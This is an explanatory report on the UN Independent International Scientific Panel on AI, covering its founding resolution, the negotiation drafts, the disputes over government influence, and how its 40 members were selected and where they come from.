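# The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

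## What is the Panel, and where did it come from?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a United Nations group of 40 experts who assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

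The Panel produces written assessments. It must give the UN one report a year, and it can add thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on one subject, whenever it thinks they are necessary. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, academics and civil society groups. Its first report, the Preliminary Report, came out on 1 July 2026, and two briefs have followed. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

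Governments are the Panel's main readers, and it has the most to offer those that cannot evaluate AI systems themselves. The Panel's *FAQ* says the members aim to "level the information playing field" by giving every member state the same assessment at the same time.

The Panel makes no rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that founded the Panel, says its reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can therefore present evidence that bears on a policy choice but cannot recommend which choice to make. For instance, it could report how often outside testers catch dangerous behaviour that a developer missed, but it could not tell states to make outside testing compulsory. The Global Dialogue has no regulatory power either, so the Panel's findings never become binding, and any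 influence they have depends on governments believing them.

### The UN bodies involved

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, and each has one vote. The UN's *Main Bodies* describes it as the only UN body with universal representation. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, unlike those of the Security Council, though they can reflect "the weight of world opinion". But the Assembly can set up bodies inside the UN and appoint people to them, and it did both for the Panel.

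The Secretary-General is the UN's chief official. According to the Better World Campaign's *UN, Explained*, the Security Council selects one every five years, subject to the Assembly's approval. António Guterres has held the post throughout the Panel's history and leaves at the end of December 2026. He recommended the 40 candidates whom the Assembly then appointed to the Panel.

The Secretary-General leads the UN Secretariat, the staff who carry out what the Assembly and the Security Council decide. The Panel has its own Secretariat, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) coordinates. It includes staff from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. According to the Panel's FAQ, they handle logistics and administration, and provide "other substantive support" when the Panel asks. They do not direct the scientific work, and the UN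 does not review or approve the findings.

### From proposal to resolution

The idea reached the Assembly through another group of experts, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body). Guterres convened it in October 2023 for 12 months to recommend how the world might govern AI. The UN chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. The Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024. The first of the report's seven recommendations was to create an independent international scientific panel on AI.

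*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, argued for a scientific panel mostly because knowledge about AI was unevenly shared. AI produces so much information that outsiders struggle to tell hype from reality, and the Advisory Body thought this confusion gave the big AI companies an advantage over policymakers and the public. Those companies also know things that nobody else does. The cost of computing power had helped to move fundamental research from universities to private corporations, raising the worry that financial interests were steering it. There was also too little scientific exchange between countries, which the Advisory Body expected to breed misperception and mistrust. A panel under the UN could collect the knowledge once for everyone and draw on researchers in countries and companies that might not otherwise deal with each other.

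There was also an argument about representation. The Advisory Body counted which countries had joined seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all seven, and 118 were party to none. The first figure is less telling than it looks, because one of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The seven countries are exactly the G7's members, and hardly any other country could have joined all seven initiatives. The second figure is stronger evidence, because a country that had joined even one initiative was not counted among the 118. That group included 48 of the 54 countries in the African Group.

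The Advisory Body was fairly specific about what it wanted:

- an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, marking where scientists agree and where they need more research
- a digest every quarter on areas where AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030
- extra reports when new risks or gaps in governance appear

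It suggested 30 to 50 members, working as volunteers for an initial period of three to five years. They would write for other scientists and the general public as well as governments.

On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body's report came out, governments took up the idea in the *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact committed member states to establish a multidisciplinary scientific panel on AI "with balanced geographic representation" and to start the Global Dialogue. It left nearly all the details open and asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to work out the terms.

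Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel "the direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation. The dates suggest a slightly less direct link. Diplomats do not write an agreement of that length in three days, so they had presumably settled on a panel before they saw the final report. They did have the Advisory Body's interim report, published in December 2023, and the two processes probably influenced each other.

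Negotiating the terms took until the following summer. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 (the founding resolution), which created both the Panel and the Global Dialogue. It recorded the adoption as "without vote", meaning that no state insisted on one. This is a small indication of the mood, because a government could easily have put its opposition to the Panel on the record. At the same meeting, according to the UN summary, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

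Supporters wanted different things from the Panel. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries), said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks but still wanted robust help with building AI capacity. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence.

The Assembly kept most of the Advisory Body's design. The Panel's size and term of office fall within the suggested ranges, and the annual report remains. Optional thematic briefs replaced the proposed quarterly digests and extra reports. The Advisory Body also proposed letting the Secretary-General review whether to extend the Panel's life, but the Assembly reserved that decision for itself and may take it up when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

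### What a scientific assessment does

The usual model for such a panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports to governments on the state of climate science. The IPCC (2024) assesses existing scientific, technical and socio-economic literature and does no research of its own, such as running climate models or taking measurements. Teams of authors judge the quality of this literature and write up what it supports as a whole. Thousands of other experts then comment on the draft over several rounds of review, and separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments, as the IPCC (2024) explains in a companion fact sheet.

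An assessment is useful because single studies are often wrong and they contradict each other. A minister's adviser who reads three papers on AI and jobs may get three different answers. An assessment gives that adviser a considered judgement on all the research, including where researchers still disagree.

The founding resolution likewise gives the Panel the job of "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The Panel does not test AI models or run experiments, so it depends on work that others have done. This arrangement suits climate, where much of the underlying research is public, better than it suits AI. UN News (2026), in its account of the Preliminary Report, notes that many safety assessments come from the companies that develop the technology. The Panel can point out that these assessments are not independent, but it cannot produce independent ones by synthesizing existing research.

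Timing is the other difficulty. In the FAQ the Panel calls itself an "early-warning system", but its mandate is to summarise research that already exists. The members acknowledge this difficulty on the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*, where they describe an evidence problem: governing AI well takes scientific evidence, but governments that wait for a clear picture may lose their chance to act. Thematic briefs help somewhat, because the Panel can issue one within months of an event instead of waiting for the next annual report.

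The Advisory Body listed the IPCC among several precedents, but wrote that none was perfectly suited to AI and that the UN should not copy any of them directly. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, raises a different worry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), Oweke describes bodies of this kind as resting on a "fragile equilibrium". Governments want assessments that take political realities into account, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Oweke argues that bodies that lose this balance lose their authority and decline.

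### Bodies that are easy to confuse with the Panel

The Advisory Body was a temporary group that gave policy advice to the Secretary-General and finished its work in 2024. The General Assembly created the Panel as a standing body, and it does not give policy advice.

The Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board still exists. It is an internal group that advises the Secretary-General and other senior UN leaders on all areas of science, not only AI.

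The International AI Safety Report causes the most confusion, because Bengio chairs that too. It is a separate expert report on the risks of general-purpose AI, begun after the United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit in 2023. The Panel also covers benefits and wider social effects. The Advisory Body listed an early version of the Safety Report among the work that a UN panel should build on. The Panel describes itself as the "first global scientific body" on AI. That description depends heavily on the word "global", because the Safety Report is older, but the UN's full membership did not appoint its authors.

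### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **26 October 2023:** Guterres convenes the Advisory Body.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Governments meet in the United Kingdom for the AI Safety Summit; work on the International AI Safety Report follows.
- **December 2023:** The Advisory Body publishes its interim report.
- **19 September 2024:** The Advisory Body releases *Governing AI for Humanity*, with a summary in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).
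- **22 September 2024:** The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact.
- **26 August 2025:** The Assembly adopts the founding resolution.
- **25 September 2025:** The UN formally launches the Global Dialogue in New York and opens its call for Panel candidates, which runs until 31 October.
- **4 February 2026:** Guterres briefs the press on the Panel.
- **12 February 2026:** The members' three-year terms begin, following their appointment by the Assembly.
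- **3 March 2026:** The Panel holds its first meeting and elects Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs.
- **April 2026:** The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gather in Madrid, their first meeting in person.
- **19 June 2026:** The Assembly hears a briefing on the Panel, available in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).
- **1 July 2026:** The Panel publishes the Preliminary Report.
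- **6–7 July 2026:** Geneva hosts the first Global Dialogue.
- **21 September 2026:** The Panel releases its first thematic brief, on AI agents and loss of human control, and announces it in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).
- **20–22 November 2026:** The second brief, on AI capacity, appears; UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* carries the earlier date and Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) the later one.
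- **23 November 2026:** At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urges states to start talks on a multilateral framework for AI risks, as reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).
- **End of December 2026:** Guterres leaves office.

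## What does the founding resolution let the Panel do?

The General Assembly set out the Panel's powers in three of the founding resolution's twelve numbered paragraphs. The first covers what the Panel produces and how it organises itself, the second covers its members' conflicts of interest, and the third covers how they are selected. Most of the others deal with the Global Dialogue. Several drafts with different wording are still on the UN's website, so readers can easily quote a rule the Assembly never adopted.

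### Reports and thematic briefs

The Panel can only assess existing research, but it can choose any subject within the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. The Assembly did not rank opportunities above risks or name any topic that the Panel must cover. It did list seven topics for the Global Dialogue, from trustworthy AI systems to open-source software. The Panel's FAQ includes many of these as examples of what members could study, but members can choose others.

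The UN General Assembly asked for one summary report a year, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In practice, the line between policy-relevant and prescriptive is blurry. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that a balanced approach to AI governance would combine binding laws with voluntary measures. It also describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Both passages lean towards particular policies without telling governments to adopt them, and a state that dislikes binding AI laws could fairly object to the first.

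Governments want different things from the Panel. When the co-chairs met the Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to UN Transcripts, the Group of 77 and China asked whether the coming report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". The European Union's delegate asked how, if the findings clearly pointed towards a policy response, the Panel would communicate that without overstepping its mandate. The Panel is not allowed to make the recommendations the Group of 77 asked about. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, describes the lack of recommendations in the Preliminary Report as a choice meant to keep the work from becoming politicised. The co-chairs may well think it wise to leave them out, but the Assembly had already made that decision.

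The Assembly asked the Panel for one annual report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", which could mean that the briefs are chapters of the report. The Panel reads this as permission to publish separate papers between reports, and governments seem content with that. At the June meeting, the EU proposed nine subjects for briefs, including cybersecurity, education and the effect of AI on children.

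The members can ignore such requests because they decide what is "necessary". In the Preliminary Report they offered to take on new tasks set by member states, but the resolution contains no procedure for setting them. They also named likely subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets. Their first two briefs were on loss of control and AI capacity, neither of which they had named.

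The Assembly set no date for the first annual report either. The FAQ describes the July 2026 report as the first annual report, while Bengio told the Assembly that the first annual report would come in 2027. A press release from the United Nations (2026) describes the 2027 report as the "first comprehensive report". The resolution is compatible with all three descriptions.

### Leadership, outside experts and the Assembly

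The Panel elects its own co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, and it can add up to three vice-chairs. It can also set up working groups, and it formed seven in 2026.

The Panel may also "consult informally with external experts". Under this clause, members can send a draft to any scientist, but no outsider has a right to see it, and members have no duty to answer comments. Formal rounds of review like the IPCC's are therefore optional for the Panel. In June 2026, less than two weeks before the Preliminary Report was published, Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might set up a way to consult non-members.

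The Panel can update the Assembly up to twice a year, in a session where delegates question the co-chairs. Because the stated purpose is "to hear views", governments can criticise the Panel's work in public but cannot amend a report or hold one back. In the June meeting, for example, the co-chairs described how the members had written the Preliminary Report, and the EU's delegate still asked what its main conclusions were. The resolution sets no minimum number of updates, so the Panel would not clearly break the rule by skipping a year, though doing so would be unwise.

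### The military exclusion

The Assembly set its most important limit on the Panel's subject matter in the resolution's preamble, where it wrote that the activities of the Panel and the Global Dialogue "are limited to the non-military domain".

The Panel has kept strictly to this limit. The United Nations report quotes the preamble as its reason for leaving out military applications of AI and lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The Panel also excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies from its mandate, "to the extent that they concern military domain".

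The last exclusion depends on who is misusing the technology. The Panel still covers misuse by private actors, and it lists chemical and biological misuse by non-state groups among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. According to the report, studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. So the Panel can assess how a terrorist group might use an AI model to help design a pathogen, but presumably not how a state weapons programme might.

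Much of the technical evidence would be the same in both cases, because researchers have to measure what the model can do whoever is using it. The exclusion probably restricts the Panel fairly little on biology, but it rules out the whole subject of autonomous weapons.

Other parts of the UN do discuss military AI. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes a report by the Secretary-General on what military AI means for international peace and security, with member states' views attached. That report focused on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which have separate talks. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, those talks spread from Geneva to New York in 2025, and the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. SIPRI adds that many of the conversations about AI, peace and security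 remain exploratory. These discussions do not give governments a shared scientific assessment of military AI like the one the Panel provides on civilian AI.

### How the text changed during the negotiations

Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated the talks, which began with consultations in January and February 2025. The United Nations (2025) condensed these consultations into a paper setting out the main elements of a possible agreement. The first full text, or zero draft, followed on 19 March.

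The zero draft described a rather different body, with two committees. The Secretary-General would have appointed an Expert Committee of 20 to oversee all of the Panel's work, and the Assembly would have elected an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to it, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), a civil society response published by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, called the two-committee structure unclear and asked for stronger safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance".

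The first revision, on 15 May, merged the committees into a single panel of 40 but gave governments a new forum. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. A separate appointment committee, half nominated by member states and half appointed by the Secretary-General, would have chosen the Panel's members.

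The second revision (Rev2), dated 4 June, removed both bodies and had the Secretary-General propose all 40 members to the Assembly. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) points out that it also added the word "non-prescriptive". This looks like a trade, in which governments may have been more willing to leave the scientists alone because the Panel could no longer tell governments what to do.

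The basic design hardly changed after that, but several of the rules did:

| | Rev2 (4 June) | Rev3 (24 June) | Rev4 (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Updates to the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year, with the co-chairs | Up to two a year, with the co-chairs |
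| Working groups and outside experts | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| What the non-military limit covers | The Compact's commitments | The resolution | The resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue | The resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue |
| "Due consideration" for nominations | From states and others | From states and others | Not mentioned | From states |
| No more than two members with the same | No limit | Nationality | Affiliation | Nationality or affiliation |

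The most important change concerns conflicts of interest. The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June only "encourages" candidates to disclose them, so a candidate could have refused and stayed eligible. The draft of 24 June "requires" disclosure, as does the adopted text. Members must also keep disclosing conflicts after their appointment, which the signatories of the ARTICLE 19 letter had asked for.

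But the negotiators also replaced Rev2's reference to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts with "all conflicts of interest" in Rev3. The remaining text refers to interests that "may affect" a member's impartiality, which probably includes potential conflicts, but perceived conflicts are harder to fit under that wording. Suppose a member's judgement is sound but an outsider has good reason to doubt it, for example because a close relative works for an AI company. Rev2 clearly covered that case, but under the adopted text the member could argue that there is nothing to disclose.

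How often the Panel would update governments changed between drafts of the resolution. The first revision had the Panel report twice a year to the Plenary on AI. Rev2 cut this to one yearly session with the whole Assembly. Rev3 allowed up to two, but did not restore the standing forum that would have met to give the Panel input. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the increase among that draft's stronger governance provisions.

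The non-military limit covered more with each revision. In Rev2, "non-military" only described what states had agreed in the Global Digital Compact. Rev3 applied the limit to the resolution, and the UN General Assembly draft of 17 July extended it to the Panel's own activities. Without that extension, Panel members might have argued that the resolution's non-military scope did not stop them from reviewing research on weapons.

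The fourth revision of the draft resolution (Rev4) removed any reference to nominations by states. For the Panel, this was a bigger change than paragraph 8, on follow-up negotiations between governments, which CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) names as the main change. Governments restored the reference to state nominations before the vote, but not the "other nominations" that earlier drafts had mentioned alongside it. Anyone could still apply through the open call, but states are the only nominators the Assembly singled out for "due consideration".

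### The dispute over the role of governments

These changes arose from a disagreement about how much say governments should have. In March 2025 Iraq's delegation set out the developing countries' position in a statement for the Group of 77 (2025). The group wanted government representatives to form a plenary and member states to elect the Panel's leadership. Independent scientists, chosen on merit, would sit in working groups below the plenary. The group "strongly" rejected a separate selection committee, which it thought unnecessary under this plan.

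The group's stated reason was that the Panel needed "political legitimacy" as well as scientific credibility. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that governments trust a scientific body when they think it responds to their priorities and represents countries like theirs, and that policymakers may find the results irrelevant if scientists work in complete isolation. A government with few AI researchers might also expect to lose out in an open competition for seats, which would explain the interest in nominations. The group also wanted fellowships and training programmes attached to the Panel, and pointed to the IPCC's scholarships as a precedent.

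Oweke writes that richer states "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke disagrees with those states, but the description fits the EU's emphasis on scientific independence in the UN summary of the adoption. The case for keeping governments out is that they can water down findings they dislike, and that scientists who know this may do so in advance. Government approval would also be impractical for a yearly report on AI. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, which Oweke accepts has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years.

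Oweke describes the developing countries as wanting only "a tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance. In the March statement, the group asked for much more. Either it had softened its position considerably by the summer or Oweke understates what it wanted.

The richer states got nearly everything they wanted on the Panel's structure. No government body oversees the work, and the members elect their own leaders. The developing countries gained mostly on membership and funding. They secured "balanced geographic representation", the reference to state nominations and a guaranteed co-chair. They also won their demand for openness about funding, since paragraph 11 requires donors' voluntary contributions to be public.

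Oweke reports much wider agreement on keeping the technology companies at a distance, but the resolution does little to ensure this. It bars only employees of the UN system from membership. Someone who works for an AI company or a government ministry can serve if they disclose any conflict of interest and the Panel does not already have two members with the same affiliation.

Governments also wanted to limit the UN's own influence over the Panel. UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds, and according to Oweke they sometimes give advice that serves their own interests. Member states were unwilling to let ODET run the Secretariat. The zero draft had named ODET, the ITU and UNESCO as sources of staff, but Rev2 removed all three names. The adopted text instead asks the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system. ODET, the ITU and UNESCO still ended up staffing the Secretariat.

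### The Oxford proposal

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) responded to the zero draft on behalf of the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. To give governments a role without letting any single one block a report, they proposed a council of 40 member states, which the Assembly would elect for three years. Some seats would go to each region, and by custom the leading AI countries would always have a place, because a panel without them would lack credibility.

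Below the council, a committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report. It would draw on four working groups of similar size, covering capabilities and risks, wider impacts, access to AI, and the Sustainable Development Goals. Together they would have about 75 to 100 experts, compared with the Panel's 40.

The council would approve the list of experts at the start and the report at the end. The experts' wording would stand unless a two-thirds majority changed it, but a state that disagreed could add a footnote of dissent. Morse and colleagues compared these footnotes to the reservations that states can attach to a treaty. They rejected the IPCC's consensus rule because a yearly report leaves no time for it. They also expected governments to publicise and use a report more if those governments had approved it.

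This is a clever compromise, but richer states might have refused it because of how the votes could fall. On a council of 40, if every member voted, 27 votes could rewrite a finding and 14 could block the report's approval. The developing countries' bloc has 134 of the UN's 193 members. With a proportional share of the council, it would hold about 28 seats, enough to amend the report without outside support. The bloc might never vote together on a scientific question, and the places reserved for leading AI countries could shift the balance. Even so, the council would give the bloc a much stronger channel of influence than the ones richer states were already opposing.

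The Oxford proposal was also stricter about industry than the founding resolution. It excluded current employees of companies and governments, and anyone earning significant consulting fees from them, from the expert committee that writes the report. Industry would have had its own advisory council, and each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties. By Oweke's count, four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for big US technology companies, and the proposal would have barred all four from the expert committee.

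### What the resolution leaves open

The largest gap is in procedure. The IPCC and its counterpart on biodiversity, IPBES, each have a plenary of member states that sets the rules on conflicts of interest, how reports are prepared and approved, and how decisions are made. In June 2025, negotiators deleted the Plenary on AI, the obvious candidate for this job, and did not assign the job to anyone else. Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that governments adopted a vague text "out of political expediency" because they could not agree on a fuller set of principles.

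Oweke concludes that the co-chairs and vice-chairs must write the rules. That may be practical, but the Assembly did not give them this power, and the 40 members acting together have at least as good a claim to it.

The resolution leaves many procedural questions open, including whether the Panel decides by vote or by consensus, how a report should treat a member who disagrees, how to replace a member who resigns, and whether a member can serve a second term.

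Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but here too the Assembly did not specify who reads the disclosures after a member's appointment, whether the public can see them, or what happens if a conflict is serious. Practice elsewhere varies widely. According to Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database, while the IPCC has a standing committee review its own experts' forms in confidence.

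The Panel's funding is also uncertain. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", so it provided no new budget. It encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. In June 2026 Bengio was already asking governments to keep paying for in-person meetings.

The loose mandate lets members change their methods as AI changes without asking 193 governments for permission, which Oweke counts among the Panel's strengths. The drawback is that members write the rules that bind them. They had little time to do it carefully, because they first met on 3 March 2026 and had to settle their working methods while writing a report for publication on 1 July.

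## How were the forty members chosen, and who are they?

The founding resolution gave the Secretary-General, António Guterres, most of the power to decide who would sit on the Panel. He had to hold an open call, choose 40 people and send their names to the General Assembly, which would then appoint them. The process took less than five months.

### The open call

Applications opened on 25 September 2025 and closed on 31 October. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) required an online form and a CV of no more than three pages, both in English.

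The UN wanted researchers who work on AI itself, in areas from machine learning to robotics and safety. It also wanted people who apply AI to health, farming or transport, and people who study how AI affects society, the economy and the law.

Members are unpaid, and the UN General Assembly requires them to "participate substantially" in meetings, drafting and reviewing. These terms are much easier to meet for people with a steady salary and an employer willing to spare them, such as professors, than for freelance researchers or staff at small charities. This may partly explain why universities employ most of the members.

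At least one government wanted to see applications before they were submitted, although the UN's instructions did not ask applicants for their government's permission. In Algeria, the University of Jijel's *Call for applications independent international scientific panel on AI* (2025) set quotas of seven applications for each regional conference of universities and ten for the higher education ministry's research directorate. Researchers had to submit their files by 20 October so that a senior ministry official could validate them before anyone applied online. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* (2025) called the same procedure a "national validation step".

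An Algerian researcher could presumably have ignored the ministry and applied directly. But when a ministry screens candidates first, the UN's reviewers may never see the people it rejected and cannot know who they were. No Algerian made the final list, and it is unclear how many other governments screened candidates.

The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Panel's FAQ. About one applicant in 65 got a seat. The 40 members have 37 nationalities, so more than 100 countries had applicants but no members.

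### The criteria

The Assembly told Guterres to choose people for their "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields and their interdisciplinary perspective, while balancing geography and gender. He also had to take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to member states' nominations. The resolution does not define "due consideration". It means at least that the UN could not ignore a government's nominee, but it does not guarantee that nominee a seat.

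The resolution's firm limits also applied: two members per nationality, two per affiliation, and no UN employees.

Guterres reached the nationality limit of two members each for China, Germany and the United States. Based on the United Nations' official list, *Panel Members*, two universities have also reached the affiliation limit. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia both work at Princeton, and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany are both at ETH Zurich. The list gives no employer for Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico or Haitao Song of China, so this check is incomplete.

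The resolution does not specify how these limits apply to a person with two nationalities, or to a professor who also works for a company. Several members do have more than one job, but no organisation on the official list appears more than twice, even if second jobs count.

### Review, recommendation and appointment

The ITU, ODET and UNESCO then carried out an "independent review" of the candidates, Guterres said in his statement on the day of the appointment, *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*.

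The word "independent" overstates the reviewers' separation from the UN. They may well have been independent of governments, but all three organisations belong to the UN system, and ODET is part of the Secretary-General's staff. All three also staff the Panel's Secretariat, so they helped choose the people they now support.

Guterres announced the 40 names on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted on them eight days later. The resolution had asked for a list of 40 people to fill 40 seats, so the Assembly had no extra candidates to choose from. According to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN information centre UNRIC, delegates approved the list as a whole by 117 votes to 2. Ukraine objected to one member and abstained from the vote.

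The members' terms all run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The resolution does not provide for staggered terms, which would have kept some experienced members in place, so the UN could have to replace the entire Panel at once.

On appointment, members also became "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without being its staff. The UN says each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about their duties from any government or other source.

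### What the UN has not explained

Outsiders can check whether the selection followed its firm limits, but not how candidates were judged. Neither the open call nor the FAQ gives a scoring method, the weight of each criterion, or the names of the individual reviewers.

The FAQ suggests that reviewers first assessed every candidate's expertise, and that the UN then picked 40 people with an eye to disciplines, regions, gender and the nominations from states. It doesn't give the number of candidates who passed the first stage. If 1,000 passed, the later criteria almost entirely determined who joined the Panel, whereas expertise mattered much more if only 100 did.

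The UN has also not said how many of the 40 members were nominated by governments. At least one apparently was, because UNRIC reports that Ukraine's delegate referred to the Russian member as the expert "nominated by the Russian Federation". Without the total, nobody can tell whether "due consideration" changed the result.

Governments that otherwise disagreed wanted the selection to be open. The Group of 77 welcomed the list but said on the day of the vote that it had always wanted a "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based" selection. The United States voted against the list, and one of its diplomats complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Mexico's delegate, however, praised the "profound sense of reflection and diligence" behind the selection.

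The American complaint seems partly fair. The UN published its criteria, the number of applicants and the final list, but it did not show how it chose the members from the applicants. It would have good reasons not to publish the scores of individual rejected applicants, but it could release the number of applicants from each country and field, and the number of government nominees at each stage, without embarrassing anyone.

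### Where the members come from, and where they work

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men. Its geographical balance is harder to judge because many members live and work outside the country listed beside their names.

The UN sorts its member states into five regional groups. The table below counts the panel's 40 members by group, first by nationality and then by the country of their main job. If the official list does not give a job's location, the second count uses the person's nationality. The United States is formally outside the groups but attends meetings of the Western European and Others Group as an observer, so the table includes it there.

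| UN regional group | By nationality | By place of work |
|---|---|---|
| African | 8 | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 9 |
| Eastern European | 3 | 2 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | 3 |
| Western European and Others | 15 | 22 |

Even by nationality, richer countries are overrepresented relative to their number. The Western European and Others Group has 15% of the UN's member states (29 of 193, if the United States is included) but 38% of the Panel's members. The African Group has 28% of the states and 20% of the members. However, it would be strange to pick scientists in proportion to the number of states, and a selection based purely on research reputation would probably have favoured rich countries even more.

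The second column differs considerably from the first. At least 11 members have their main job outside their country of nationality, and seven of those have moved to a different regional group, the same one in every case. For example, Hoda Heidari of Iran works at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. No member has clearly moved in the other direction.

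*Diversity of Thought and Experience* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) reports a similar count for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, with an even bigger shift. It finds that nine members work in the United States and four in the United Kingdom, while the number for Africa falls from eight to three.

The official list clearly places only seven in the United States. The other two could be, for example, Maximilian Nickel, a German who works for Meta, and Maria Ressa, who is also a professor at Columbia University in New York. The difference for Africa is probably Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde, who runs CoastGIS, a company whose place of operation the list does not give.

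Seven members working in one country is already a lot for a Panel that allows only two members per nationality. If the Assembly had applied the same limit to the country where members work, at least five of the seven could not have served.

How much this matters depends on what the balance is for. Kherroubi Garcia calls the Panel more representative of the Global North than of the global majority, but does not think the shift is all bad, because people who emigrate keep their identities and gain experience by moving. That seems right if the aim is to include different perspectives. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton may notice things about an AI system that an American colleague would miss.

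But it is a weaker answer if the aim is to learn how AI works in practice in poorer countries. For that, the Panel will rely heavily on a few people. Joyce Nakatumba Nabende heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda. Vukosi Marivate, at the University of Pretoria, co-founded Masakhane and the Deep Learning Indaba, two African networks of AI researchers. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian, leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya. Tegawendé Bissyandé is a less clear-cut case because he is a professor in Luxembourg, but he also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

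The UN used a merit-based open call and found researchers from poorer countries at universities abroad. This was a likely result, because researchers from those countries who build strong international reputations often do so at foreign universities.

The panel also crosses serious political divides, with members who are citizens of the United States, China and Russia, and of Iran and Israel, which have no diplomatic relations with each other. Global Issues' *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres* (2026) raised the concern that such a group might struggle to agree. Amandeep Singh Gill, the head of ODET, replied that scientists had worked together even during the Cold War.

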